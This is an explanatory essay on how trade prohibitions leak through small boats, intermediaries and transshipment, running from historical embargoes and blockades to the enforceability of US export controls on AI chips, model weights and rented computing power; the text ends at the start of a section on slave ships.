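# How trade prohibitions leak through small vessels, intermediaries and transshipment, and how far export controls on AI can be enforced

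## What does it mean for a trade prohibition to leak?

A trade prohibition is a legal ban on trading certain goods or trading with certain parties. States have imposed such bans for centuries, in war to cut an enemy off from supplies and in peace to keep weapons, or the means of making them, away from a rival. Hardly any ban has stopped the trade altogether. Some of the goods still arrive in small boats, under another firm's name or through a neighbouring country, and these goods are usually called leakage. The most closely watched ban today is the United States' control on the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to sell the most powerful of these chips to China.

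Embargoes, blockades, sanctions and export controls differ in whom they bind and where officials enforce them, though people often use the terms interchangeably. An embargo is a state's order to its own traders to stop dealing with a foreign country, either in everything or in one class of goods such as arms. It binds people and ships under that state's jurisdiction, and the state enforces it in its own ports and courts. A foreigner with no tie to the state may keep trading. A blockade is a wartime measure in which a navy closes the enemy's coast to ships of every flag, including neutral ones, and captures those that try to pass.

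"Sanction", the loosest of these words, covers measures against a named government, firm or person, whether a single state imposes them or the United Nations Security Council obliges its members to. Banks do much of the enforcement, because freezing the target's money is a common measure. An export control forbids anyone to send listed goods, software or technology abroad without a licence. Officials apply it first when they review licence applications, before anything has moved, and then at the border. One shipment can fall under several of these regimes at once, and the vocabulary overlaps too. The American chip controls are export controls, but they define many of their forbidden buyers using "Country Group D:5", a list of countries, including China, that are under a US arms embargo.

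### How United States export law works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls goods with both civil and military uses. It works from a list of items, such as advanced chips (entry 3A090) and the computers that contain them (entry 4A090). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* explains that whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item's place in the list, the country of destination, the end user (who finally holds or uses the goods) and the end use (what the goods are used for). BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign parties to whom nobody may send controlled items without a licence. It pursues civil penalties itself and leaves wilful or knowing violations to the Department of Justice.

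A seller's liability depends largely on what it knew. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" in the regulations includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller who strongly suspects the truth and ships anyway cannot plead ignorance. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that warning signs in a transaction, or "red flags", create a duty to inquire, and that an exporter may not "self-blind" by avoiding the relevant information. But Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and the firms that build servers around its chips are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the goods on, unless they knew that the reseller meant to divert them.

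The obligation continues after goods leave the United States. US jurisdiction covers all goods of US origin, everything shipped from the United States, foreign-made goods with more than a set share of US content (generally 25 per cent, or 10 per cent for sanctioned destinations) and certain foreign goods made with US technology or equipment, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*. US agencies sum this up in the phrase "the law follows the goods". A reseller in Malaysia who passes a controlled server to a forbidden buyer therefore breaks American law, even without ever having been to the United States. BIS can impose a civil penalty on its own authority, as Avellar and Grunewald explain, but a criminal case against the reseller needs an indictment and then a foreign government willing to extradite.

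The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the chip controls on 7 October 2022 and reinforced them on 17 October 2023; the tightened rules took effect on 17 November 2023. The second round was partly a response to leakage. BIS had seen Chinese entities use third countries to obtain or access restricted items, and it extended the licence requirement to more destinations, including Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, as Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) reported.

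The 2023 rules applied the ban to companies as well as places. An exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a firm with its headquarters or parent company in China, even if the chips are going to the firm's office in another country. BIS later stopped enforcing a broader framework that had absorbed part of this requirement, which left exporters unsure whether the older rule had lapsed too. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the bureau has since said the older rule did not lapse. A chip can therefore leak without entering China, for example if it is supplied without a licence to a Chinese firm's office in Singapore.

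### What the controls cover

Chips are the oldest and most tangible thing the AI controls cover. They travel inside servers, carry serial numbers, and can be in only one place at a time. BIS grades them by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 8,000, as does one that performs 500 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Because chips differ so much in computing power, analysts often express totals in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same capacity.

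Model weights are the file of learned numbers that makes a trained AI model work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models, but BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the framework. In June 2026 the Commerce Department instead treated an AI model as an item under export law and providing access to that model as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this claim of jurisdiction novel. BIS formally withdrew the framework in November 2026. Weights fit the idea of leakage awkwardly because copying the file leaves the original in place, and one complete copy gives the recipient everything that a thousand would.

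Rented computing power is even harder to think of as cargo, because only data cross the border. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says, roughly, that "remote access" generally means using chips in another company's data centre without receiving any hardware, software or technology. Such use is most naturally measured in chips multiplied by hours. BIS expressly made this kind of renting subject to licensing in its November 2026 rule.

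Since the autumn of 2026, official American documents have called AI "Super Intelligence" or "SI". An executive order of 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), tells federal agencies to use these terms instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". In the text reprinted by the Hindustan Times, the new term has the same legal definition as the old one, so the change does not imply anything about a system's capabilities. The order also leaves earlier regulations unchanged, so the same control can appear under two names. BIS wrote of AI model weights in January 2025, but Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), which describes the rule that abolished the control on them, calls them "Super Intelligence (SI) model weights".

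### From the maker to the forbidden user

A company in China might want AI servers that it is not allowed to have. The chip designer sells the chips to a server builder, which mounts them and sells the finished servers to a distributor. Either firm could refuse the sale, but neither has a reason to, since its buyer is a large and familiar business. The distributor then sells to a reseller, where supervision gets much harder. Avellar and Grunewald count only a few major distributors (they name TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics), whereas the resellers are numerous, mostly small and spread around the world.

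Our reseller has an order from a firm in Southeast Asia that calls itself a data-centre operator. A careful seller would ask whether the firm has any history in the business and whether its building has enough electricity and cooling to run the machines. BIS included the second question in its May 2025 guidance. If the destination requires a licence, a BIS official can ask the same questions and refuse the application. Otherwise, BIS receives no application, and the reseller's own diligence is the only check on the buyer before shipment.

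The next party involved is the freight forwarder, the firm that arranges transport. The exporter or its forwarder must file the details of the shipment electronically before departure, and BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs can all consult the filing. Customs officers can detain the pallet at the port, but the declaration they check can be false and still match the invoice and the bill of lading if the same people wrote all three. The bank that handles the payment may see evidence that customs officers do not. US prosecutors charged the operators of ALX Solutions, a Californian company, in August 2025, and the complaint alleges that the company received about $1 million from a company in China that was not listed anywhere as a recipient of the goods.

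If the pallet only changes ship, owner or paperwork in the third country and then moves on, that is transshipment, which is common in lawful trade but can also hide a destination. If the buyer takes delivery under a lawful export and then sends the servers to the forbidden user, that is diversion. BIS can send an officer to check that the servers are at the location listed in the paperwork (ALX failed such an end-use check in Singapore, according to Morrison Foerster). Local customs could stop the pallet on its way out, but only if local law gives them grounds to, and an American licensing rule is not by itself local law. Once the pallet has left the third country, there are no further chances to stop it. Chinese customs officers have no duty to enforce an American ban, and Avellar and Grunewald observe that diverted computing power is hard to track or reclaim.

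All of these checkpoints except the physical inspections depend on a description of the buyer supplied by the buyer or an intermediary acting for it. Most evasion consists of supplying a description that is forged or lacks substance.

### Evasion and avoidance

Evasion is getting the prohibited thing by breaking the law. Avoidance is acting so that the law does not apply, usually by getting a legal substitute that works nearly as well. More inspectors can reduce evasion but not avoidance, which ends only when someone rewrites the rule.

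Buying a permitted substitute is the simplest form of avoidance. The October 2022 test for restricted chips took account of how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so a powerful chip with slower connections could fall outside the controls, and buying one was not evasion. The 2023 revision dropped that criterion and added a limit on performance density, roughly the processing power per unit of chip area, to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips", a phrase quoted in Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023).

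A chip that reaches China under an export licence has not leaked, because a licensed purchase is neither evasion nor avoidance. Since January 2026, BIS has considered applications to sell China some advanced chips, including the Nvidia H200, case by case instead of presuming a refusal, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. One condition caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States (Federal Register, 2026).

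The boundary between avoiding a prohibition and violating it can be unstable, as the renting of chips abroad shows. The 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not expressly state whether a data centre that rents its chips to a Chinese customer holds them "for" that customer. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations. Chinese firms that could not buy the best chips therefore rented time on them elsewhere, apparently within the law. With its November 2026 rule, BIS took the position that the 2023 wording had prohibited this all along. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) openly mocks that position, and some evidence supports the criticism. WilmerHale points out that BIS had backed a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which would have been odd if it thought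 it already had them. If BIS is nonetheless right, several years of supposed avoidance were violations, though it would be hard to call a firm that relied on the bureau's own advice a wilful evader.

Rented computing power does not count as leakage of chips in the strict sense, because on either reading no chip moved, but a Chinese developer may still have used it to train a model.

### How much leaks, and why seizures do not say

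Leakage can be measured as a quantity, L, which is the amount of a banned good that reaches the forbidden destination, or as a share, L/N, where N is the amount that would have reached it without the ban. If 50,000 chips are smuggled, the share is 5 per cent when N is one million and 50 per cent when N is 100,000. An analyst needs L to work out what the recipient can build, and L/N to work out how far the ban has cut the trade. N has to be estimated, because nobody can observe sales that did not happen.

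Both figures differ from a count of all the chips in the forbidden country, because that count includes chips bought before the ban, chips sold under license, and permitted models.

Governments mostly publish what they have caught. Suppose officers seize S chips, and that this is a fraction p of all the chips that smugglers tried to send. If the rest arrive, then

L = S × (1 − p) / p.

If officials seize 100 smuggled chips, another 100 got through if they caught half of all attempts, but 1,900 got through if they caught one in twenty. The seizure report is the same in both cases. To know what share they catch, officials would need a record of the shipments they missed, or at least a random sample of all cargo, but they normally search cargo that already looks suspicious.

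Figures from criminal cases can also combine completed and attempted exports. The Justice Department valued the chips in Operation Gatekeeper, a smuggling case it announced in December 2025, at at least $160 million, but that sum covers both, so some of it belongs in L and some in S.

A trend in seizures also does not reveal the trend in leakage. Suppose smugglers try to send 1,000 chips in one year, and officers seize 100 while 900 get through. The next year, better inspection raises the share caught to a quarter, and smugglers who learn of this try to send only 400. Officers again seize 100 chips, so the annual report shows no progress, although leakage has fallen from 900 chips to 300.

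## Why do small vessels get through?

Some smugglers send less when officers catch a larger share, as in the example above, while others carry on despite losses that would ruin an ordinary merchant. Much depends on how much they lose with each capture. The owner of a small boat can afford to lose it, and the boat is hard to pick out among other small boats.

Smugglers often split a sea voyage in two. A large ship carries the goods most of the way, sometimes lawfully, to a neutral harbour near the banned destination or to an anchorage just outside its territorial waters. Small craft then take the cargo ashore. Their leg is short, so a crew can wait for fog or a moonless night and be back by morning. Fishermen and coastal traders use the same waters, so a patrol looking for smugglers has to stop some of them too.

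Splitting a cargo among several boats makes a total loss much less likely, though it does not by itself reduce the average loss. If every craft runs a 30 per cent risk of capture, the trader loses 30 per cent of the goods on average, whether he uses one ship or ten boats. But he loses everything three times in ten with one ship, and only about six times in a million with ten boats if each capture is independent of the others. A trader with little capital can therefore survive some bad luck. The boats gain more if they cross together, because a patrol ship can board only one vessel at a time. If it has time to stop two of the ten, it takes a fifth of the cargo, when it could have taken all of it from a single ship.

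### When a run pays

Suppose the goods cost V at the source and sell for P on the forbidden side, and the run itself costs c in wages, fuel and bribes. If officers capture the boat, the trader earns nothing from the sale and also loses K, which is the value of the craft plus any penalties. With a chance of capture q, his expected profit is

(1 − q) × P − V − c − q × K,

and this is positive as long as

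q < (P − V − c) / (P + K).

Suppose goods cost 100 and sell for 300, with running costs of 20. In a cheap boat, with K = 10, the run is profitable on average if the chance of capture is below 180/310, or 58 per cent. For a costly ship, with K = 400, the limit falls to 180/700, or 26 per cent. If patrols caught one vessel in three, the ship would lose money on average, while the boat would still make a good profit.

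Tighter patrols can also make the goods scarce and raise their price. If P doubles to 600, the ship's limit rises from 26 to 48 per cent and the boat's from 58 to 79 per cent. The patrols therefore increase the reward for the smugglers they miss. But buyers purchase less at the higher price, so total leakage can fall even as each run becomes more profitable.

A state can also make each capture more expensive for the trader. Fines or forfeitures that raised the cheap boat's K from 10 to 400 would lower its limit to the ship's 26 per cent without extra patrols. But the crew of a cheap boat may have nothing to forfeit, and a prison sentence is hard to express in money. The formula also assumes that the trader cares only about average profit, and it does not determine how many boats and willing crews there are.

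### Jefferson's embargo, 1807–1809

In December 1807 the United States banned its own ships from sailing to foreign ports. President Thomas Jefferson hoped that losing American trade would force Britain and France to respect American rights at sea. According to Levy's *Embargo Acts (1807–1809)*, Congress passed five embargo acts during the fifteen months the policy lasted. Trade between American ports remained legal, which gave smugglers cover.

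Passamaquoddy Bay, between Maine and New Brunswick, was well suited to smuggling because the border through it was ill-defined and the people on either shore were neighbours. A coasting vessel could carry flour to the American side as domestic trade, and a small boat could then take it across the bay. On Lake Champlain, which runs north from New York and Vermont into Canada, people openly took goods across the border on large rafts and boats, according to teaching material from Monticello (2017), the museum at Jefferson's former home. American vessels also met British ships off the Atlantic coast, often with the help of the British navy.

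Some figures survive because the trade was lawful on the Canadian side. Records at St John, in Lower Canada, list £140,000 of goods that smugglers brought by water in 1808, 31 per cent more than in 1807, according to Citizendium's *Embargo of 1807*, an encyclopedia article that deserves some caution. Shipments of ashes, used in making soap, nearly doubled to £54,000, while lumber fell by 23 per cent to £11,200. One would expect a ban to shift trade this way, towards goods worth more for their bulk, though demand may also have changed. The total covers one crossing point and excludes the herds that drovers took over the land border.

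Congress responded by tightening the rules on lawful traffic. According to Monticello, the Enforcement Act of April 1808 restricted ships and coasting vessels from leaving for any port or district next to foreign territory. Another enforcement law followed in 1809. Smugglers hid among honest coastal traders, so the government had to interfere with both, and it depended on local officers to do so. On Lake Champlain, customs officials enforced the law vigorously throughout, according to Citizendium. In New London, Connecticut, the customs collector, Jedidiah Huntington, belonged to the party that opposed the embargo. He gave numerous vessels "special permission" to make foreign voyages, according to the local history *Thomas Jefferson and the Embargo of 1807*.

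With a collector like Huntington, q was close to zero for ships of any size, so merchants did not need small boats. Boats and rafts mattered where officers were trying to enforce the embargo. Congress ended the embargo in 1809. Callaway's *The Cost of Being In Between* attributes that decision to falling government revenue and growing opposition at home.

### Running the Union blockade, 1861–1865

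During the American Civil War, the Union navy tried to close the ports of the Confederacy, the seceding Southern states. Merchant ships brought European goods to British-ruled Nassau or Bermuda, or to Spanish-ruled Havana. Blockade runners, the ships that slipped past the patrols, carried the goods on to Confederate ports and came back with cotton.

At first, blockade runners hardly needed to hide. In April 1862 the Union navy had 226 ships for 3,549 miles of coast, or about one for every sixteen miles. Many of these were sailing vessels of limited use. The British consul at Charleston wrote that month, in a letter quoted by American Heritage, that not a day passed without an arrival or a departure.

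The blockading force eventually grew from a dozen vessels to three hundred, and the smallest runners suffered most. According to the American Battlefield Trust's *The Blockade Runners*, Union crews captured or burned the schooners, small sailing ships that worked the inlets and sounds, one after another, and the schooners gradually disappeared without being replaced. Small size alone was not enough to get a vessel through. Schooners were cheap, but they were slow compared with the steam warships that came to lie off the inlets, and owners who lost them on most voyages could still go bankrupt.

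Purpose-built steamers took over from schooners. They were much more expensive, but they had shallow hulls, low profiles and grey paint, and were hard to see and catch. Historical Marker Project's *Blockade-Running* reports that steam-powered runners made 1,300 attempts to enter Southern ports and that more than 1,000 succeeded, a rate of at least 77 per cent. If a ship faced the same odds on the way out, it would complete a round trip 59 per cent of the time, and five in a row about 7 per cent of the time.

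Those odds were good enough because owners profited on both the outbound and inbound trips. The blockade raised the price of cotton abroad and of manufactured goods in the South, according to Civil War Encyclopedia's *Naval Battles*. The documentary *Blockade Runners* reports that the Anglo-Confederate Trading Company once paid dividends of over 2,000 per cent. With profits that high, an owner could lose a ship after a few voyages and still come out ahead.

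Emerging Civil War's *On Dark Nights* (2022) also gives 1,300 attempts, by approximately 350 runners, but adds that only 300 ships got through without capture. Because the 300 are ships and the 1,300 are voyages, dividing one by the other does not give a success rate. It would wrongly suggest that three runs in four failed, the reverse of the other account. The figure of 300 is doubtful even as a count of ships. It leaves about fifty lost vessels to account for nearly 300 failed runs, and 34 wrecks lie around Wilmington, North Carolina, alone.

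A more serious problem is that a success rate counts only the ships that tried to run the blockade, and omits merchant ships that would have called at Charleston in peacetime but stayed away. In the terms of the previous section, L/N can be low even when most runs succeed, because the blockade may have reduced trade mainly by deterring ships from trying. The figures for steamers also omit the schooners that the navy had driven out.

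The count also makes no distinction between a successful run that delivered rifles and one that delivered champagne. According to *Blockade Runners*, private goods such as brandy, champagne and silk dresses filled most of the cargo space. Owners carried whatever earned the most profit for the space it took up.

Runners also faced obstacles other than the patrols. According to Campbell's account of the Galveston trade, the 725-nautical-mile route from Havana to Galveston, Texas, crossed fairly empty sea, but there was little transport from Texas to the rest of the Confederacy after the Union took Vicksburg and Port Hudson on the Mississippi in 1863. Skilled men were scarce too. One runner, Taylor, recalled that high pay attracted many would-be pilots in Havana, but the man he finally hired turned out to be "absolutely worthless".

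### Rum Row, 1920–1933

Under Prohibition, the United States banned the manufacture, sale and import of alcoholic drinks. This time smugglers transferred their cargo at sea instead of in a neutral harbour. William McCoy, a pioneer of the trade, loaded schooners at Nassau or at Saint-Pierre et Miquelon, French islands off Newfoundland, and anchored in international waters. There he ran what Defense Media Network calls a floating liquor store for small, fast launches known as contact boats. The line of ships off New York became known as Rum Row, and similar lines formed off the Virginia Capes, New Orleans, Galveston and San Francisco.

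By 1925 liquor smuggling had taken the form it kept until Prohibition ended, according to a history published by the US Department of Defense. Ships loaded lawful cargoes in Canada, Mexico, British Honduras or the West Indies, with papers naming a destination where liquor was legal. They stopped at an agreed point outside American waters, which for this purpose extended twelve miles or one hour's sail from the coast (a 1924 treaty with Britain used the hour's sail). The Coast Guard could harass the ships there but not seize them.

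This arrangement put the risk on the vessel that was cheaper to lose. The large ship had a high K but very little chance of capture if it stayed outside the limit. The contact boat had to enter American waters, but it was cheap, fast and at sea for only a few hours. Each owner had his own break-even point, and both could make a good profit.

The *Greypoint*, a British steamer carrying 1,400 fifty-gallon drums of alcohol, shows what could happen when a large ship came too close to shore. According to the US Coast Guard, Ensign Charles Duke boarded it near New York from a 36-foot picket boat and seized it. Its papers showed that it had left Saint-Pierre for Nassau nine days earlier. Duke then waited alone with 22 prisoners for several hours while his boat, which had no radio, went for help. One small patrol craft had stopped 70,000 gallons, and it would have had to catch a great many contact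 boats to stop the same amount.

Seizures like this were rare in the early years. The Coast Guard had 89 vessels for the whole American coast and seized less than an estimated 5 per cent of the flow, according to Sea History (2019). That figure depends on a guess about the total flow, but even a large error would not matter here, because the cheap boat in the example above makes a profit up to a 58 per cent chance of capture.

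The US Coast Guard's *The Long Blue Line* describes how Rear Admiral William Reynolds, the head of the Coast Guard, and Andrew Mellon, the Treasury secretary, asked Congress for more money in 1924. Over two years the service grew from 4,364 people to 9,265. It borrowed twenty destroyers from the navy and acquired 223 cabin cruisers and 100 smaller boats. Its budget rose from $9.3 million in 1923 to over $24 million in 1927, according to The Maritime Executive's *Catching Rumrunners*.

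If captures had grown only as fast as staff, the share seized would have stayed below 11 per cent. The expansion could still hurt the smugglers in other ways. When American officers began examining ships further out, Rum Row moved beyond twelve nautical miles, which gave the contact boats a longer and more expensive run. Better equipment helped both sides. The Coast Guard used radio direction finding, which locates a transmitter from the bearing of its signal, to find the mother ships and their shore stations, and smugglers used it to find the Coast Guard's cutters. Powerful criminal syndicates soon displaced McCoy and other small operators.

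### Dhows and the arms embargo on Yemen

The United Nations Security Council has banned arms supplies to the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, since April 2015. Some weapons reach them by dhow, a traditional vessel that also carries ordinary goods around the Arabian Sea and the Gulf of Aden. The US Navy seized weapons from two dhows in February and May 2021. The markings on these weapons matched those from earlier seizures, and UN investigators thought this suggested a common pattern of supply.

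The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen reported in an early account that dhows and smaller boats carried most of the smuggled weapons and ammunition. The boats usually landed their cargo on beaches in the south-east, in areas nominally under government control. Somalia serves as a nearby staging post. The *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025) traces dhow routes from several places on the Somali coast to the Yemeni provinces of Hadramawt and Shabwah, from which the arms continue overland.

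Some dhows make the whole journey from Iran to Yemen. The Maritime Executive's *Iranian Smuggling to the Houthis Continues* (2026) describes one that Yemeni forces stopped on 23 March 2026, eleven days after it left the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas for Salif, a Houthi-controlled port. It was carrying medical supplies and materials for making drones. A dhow carrying only the medical supplies could have made the same trip legitimately. In July a pro-government force used speedboats to surround another boat in the Bab al-Mandeb strait, at the entrance to the Red Sea, and found what it said were parts for manufacturing weapons, according to The National's *Dramatic speedboat raid in Bab Al Mandeb strait halts weapons shipment* (2026).

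A dhow can also carry a large cargo. In June 2025 Yemeni forces seized more than 750 tons of ammunition and hardware, including anti-ship missiles, from a single dhow that had sailed from Djibouti. A merchant would struggle to recover from such a loss. But many of the weapons resembled Iranian models, and if a state is supplying an ally, P is the political value of the delivery to the supplier rather than a market price. That value may justify a rate of loss far above the one at which a trader would break even.

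The UN also inspects cargo bound for Yemen, though the scheme began as a way to let food in. A Saudi-led coalition imposed a blockade in March 2015, and by June imports had fallen to 15 per cent of their pre-crisis level, according to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2016). The UN Verification and Inspection Mechanism (UNVIM) started work in Djibouti in May 2016 to speed up lawful trade. Shipping companies notify it of deliveries to ports outside government control, and its staff review the papers and either clear the ship or send inspectors. By 30 August 2016 it had processed 195 vessels and inspected ten.

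Security Council Report does not say whether the duty to notify applies to vessels of every size. Even if it does, small craft can escape the scheme, because UNVIM relies on shippers to apply and a dhow heading for a beach files no application. Shippers have to apply at least five days before arrival and name a port, according to Maritime Professional's *Gard Alert* (2016). By January 2023 the scheme had cleared more than 1,799 vessels carrying over 38.5 million tonnes, according to UNOPS, the UN agency that runs it. That averages about 21,400 tonnes a ship, so UNVIM deals chiefly with large merchant vessels.

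A ship can still pick up contraband after it passes inspection. Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, reported evidence that some inspected ships meet dhows before entering a Houthi port, probably to load weapons. The dhows then don't have to approach the Yemeni coast.

States have added patrols and investigators. In May 2026 Yemen's coastguard paraded at least four 11-metre catamarans and eight 22-metre patrol boats. It has only 11 nautical miles of water to watch between Djibouti and the Yemeni island of Perim, but supplies could still cross the Red Sea from Eritrea, according to The Maritime Executive's *Yemeni Government Strengthens Grip on Coastline*. In November the Security Council asked for the Yemen sanctions panel to grow from four members to six, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council reauthorizes Yemen sanctions* (2026). The new resolution adds maritime-security expertise and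 seeks to restrict drone and missile components, according to Gulf News' *UN Security Council renews sanctions on Yemen's Houthis*.

Closing the sea route would not stop the supply. The panel said in 2025 that land crossings had reportedly become the main smuggling routes, with drone parts hidden in vehicles or in other shipments from Oman. Oman replied that it guarded the border strictly. The panel had no arms expert at the time, so its ranking of the routes is tentative, but it called the embargo "totally ineffective" unless UN member states enforce it properly.

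### Where large ships do better

Fuel and grain are worth little per tonne, and small boats are an expensive way to carry them. Suppose a quantity of fuel costs 100 and sells for 130. If carrying it in small boats costs 40, the trade loses money even without patrols. Carrying it in a tanker might cost 5. With K = 100, the trade is then profitable as long as the chance of capture is below 25/230, or about 11 per cent.

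A smuggler needs a port that will receive him and either papers that satisfy inspectors or a route on which nobody stops him. In 2026 Yemen's coastguard stopped a product tanker that it said had lacked the necessary permits and inspection, but the ship had already delivered its cargo to the Houthi-controlled port of Ras Isa, according to The Maritime Executive's *Yemen Coast Guard Stops Tanker After Delivery to Houthi-Controlled Port*. Lloyd's List reported that the bulk carrier *Zafar* loaded grain in Russian-occupied Crimea with its tracking signal off, then called at Djibouti, where the UN's inspection mechanism for Yemen (UNVIM) approved its voyage to Salif.

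Large ships can also work better than small ones for smuggling compact goods, provided that the smuggler does not own the ship. In November 2024 customs officers at Aden opened a container from China declared as 592 cartons of school supplies for about fifty companies. They found three undeclared cartons of electronics, including ten devices for receiving ships' navigational data. The sender risked only the electronics and the freight charge, because the container line unknowingly provided the ship. K was therefore even lower than for a cheap boat, and there was much more lawful traffic around the contraband.

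Officers at Aden found more of this cargo after air strikes damaged the port of Hodeidah and ships diverted to Aden, where the government controls customs. In July 2025 they opened two containers originally bound for Hodeidah and found mostly undeclared goods, including carbon fibre suitable for drone wings. The senders had not tried to conceal the goods because they expected them to arrive at a friendly port. Advanced chips are similarly light and valuable, and smuggling them is more like sending a carton in an ordinary commercial shipment than landing a dhow on a beach.

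## What may a state do to stop ships at sea?

The US Coast Guard could see the ships of Rum Row and knew what they were selling, but could not seize them while they stayed far enough from shore. In peacetime, a merchant ship on the high seas (waters beyond any state's territory) is normally under the sole jurisdiction of its flag state, the country where it is registered. A foreign warship may board it only with that state's consent or on one of a few grounds recognised in treaties. A navy at war has much wider powers.

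The Straits Times' *EU naval force boards vessel in Indian Ocean* describes how a European Union (EU) naval mission boarded the tanker *Soufia 1* on 1 December 2026. Other maritime agencies and people in the shipping industry supplied the information. The mission's commander sent a helicopter and two small boats to meet the tanker about 70 nautical miles off Oman, and Spanish commandos slid down ropes onto its deck. They had the authority to board because the tanker was suspected of having no flag. They inspected and photographed the ship's papers, and after further consultation the mission concluded that it had none.

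The tanker was empty, and the mission let it sail on. To keep a ship, a navy has to divert it to a port that will accept it, and then somebody has to prove a case in court against the ship or its cargo.

### Blockade, contraband and the voyage in two parts

In *The Prize Cases* (1863), the US Supreme Court held that a state may capture neutral ships for breaching a blockade only if a war actually exists and the neutrals have notice of the blockade. Under the Declaration of Paris of 1856, a blockade must also be effective, which rules out declaring one with no force off the coast to maintain it.

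A blockade applies to all cargo, whereas the law of contraband applies only to goods useful for fighting. However, a warship may capture contraband bound for the enemy anywhere outside neutral waters, even without a blockade.

Ships taking supplies for the Confederacy from London to Nassau appeared to be trading between two neutral ports. Union cruisers captured some of them anyway, and the owners contested the captures in prize courts, which decide whether a wartime capture was lawful. The Supreme Court sided with the navy under the doctrine of continuous voyage. If the owner of the goods intended them to go on by sea from the neutral port to a blockaded one, both legs count as one voyage, and a warship may capture the goods on the first leg.

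The US Supreme Court condemned the British steamer *Bermuda* and its cargo on this ground in 1865. According to the court's report of the case, the merchants had left the final destination so "skillfully open" that it was not easy to prove. The court's record of the *Springbok* case shows that the customs certificate, the manifest and the log all named Nassau. But the master also had orders to report there to an agent who would tell him how to deliver the cargo. The court condemned the cargo and released the ship, whose owners might not have known where the goods were going. Britain relied on this American ruling in the First World War, as a 1915 newspaper item, *Up Against Their Own Judgment*, pointed out.

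The *Peterhoff* case raised the harder question of what a state may do when the last leg of a cargo's journey is over land. In February 1863, a Union warship in the Caribbean captured this British steamer, which was sailing from London to the mouth of the Rio Grande. Barges were to take its cargo, worth $650,000, up the river to Matamoros, a Mexican town opposite Brownsville in Confederate Texas. Matamoros had been unimportant before the war but had suddenly become a port of immense trade.

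In *The Peterhoff*, the US Supreme Court held that the Union blockade did not include the mouth of the Rio Grande, which was partly Mexican, and that a naval blockade could not affect trade over land. Neutrals could therefore ship ordinary goods to Matamoros even if they meant to supply Texas from there. The judges acknowledged that this trade seriously weakened the blockade, but said the remedy lay with the government, which could have occupied the Texan bank or, with Mexico's consent, the Mexican one.

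Contraband was liable to capture even if it would finish its journey by land. The court treated articles made for war as contraband whenever they were bound for enemy territory. Articles with both military and civilian uses were contraband only if they were going to the enemy's forces, and purely peaceful goods never were. The *Peterhoff* was carrying artillery harness, 14,450 pairs of army boots and 5,580 pairs of "government regulation gray blankets". The judges did not believe that these were for general sale in Matamoros, so they condemned them, along with the owner's other cargo. They did not condemn the remaining dual-use goods, because nobody had proved that those had a military destination.

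### The blockade of Iran in 2026

The United States applied the same body of law to Iran during their war in 2026. It began to blockade all Iranian ports on 13 April. Three days later the US Navy issued a list of contraband, which the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC) passed on to merchant shipping in its *Blockade Update* (2026). Under the list, American forces may capture weapons bound for Iran anywhere outside neutral territory. They may capture integrated circuits and computing systems, which are "conditional contraband", when the circumstances point to a military use. The list also includes crude oil, partly on the ground that it sustains Iran's war economy, a looser test than the one in *The Peterhoff*.

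Neutral territory includes a neutral country's territorial waters, typically the first 12 nautical miles from its coast, according to Kuehne+Nagel's *US claims right to seize Iran-linked vessels anywhere beyond neutral waters*. A warship has to wait until a ship with suspect cargo leaves those waters before stopping it.

American warships enforce the blockade from the Gulf of Oman rather than close to Iran's ports. They watch ships leave port and clear the Strait of Hormuz before turning them back, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Iranian sea trade blocked as six ships forced to turn back*. In the first two months they redirected more than 140 vessels, disabled nine and let over 50 pass in support of humanitarian aid, according to *U.S. Forces to Resume Naval Blockade Against Iran* (2026) from CENTCOM, the US military command for the region. The United States lifted the blockade in June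 and resumed it on 14 July. From then until late November its forces redirected 158 vessels, and they have disabled at least 15 since the spring, according to Associated Press' *US military says it disabled another ship* (2026). Three Indian sailors died in June when American forces struck the tanker *Settebello*.

As with the Union blockade, these figures leave out the ships that stayed at home.

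The legality of the US blockade of Iran is disputed. James Holmes of the Naval War College told Deccan Herald's *War Live* that a blockade need not be airtight to count as effective, while another analyst there said that some would consider a worldwide one too broad to be lawful. *The US naval blockade of Iran*, in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times, argues that the blockade is illegal because the war is. It cites the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, who says most experts think the initial American attack had no valid basis in self-defence. Holmes also ties the blockade's legality to that of the military campaign, and calls a blockade an act of war. A government that wanted to use these powers to keep chips from China would therefore have to go to war with China first.

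### Slave ships and the need for consent

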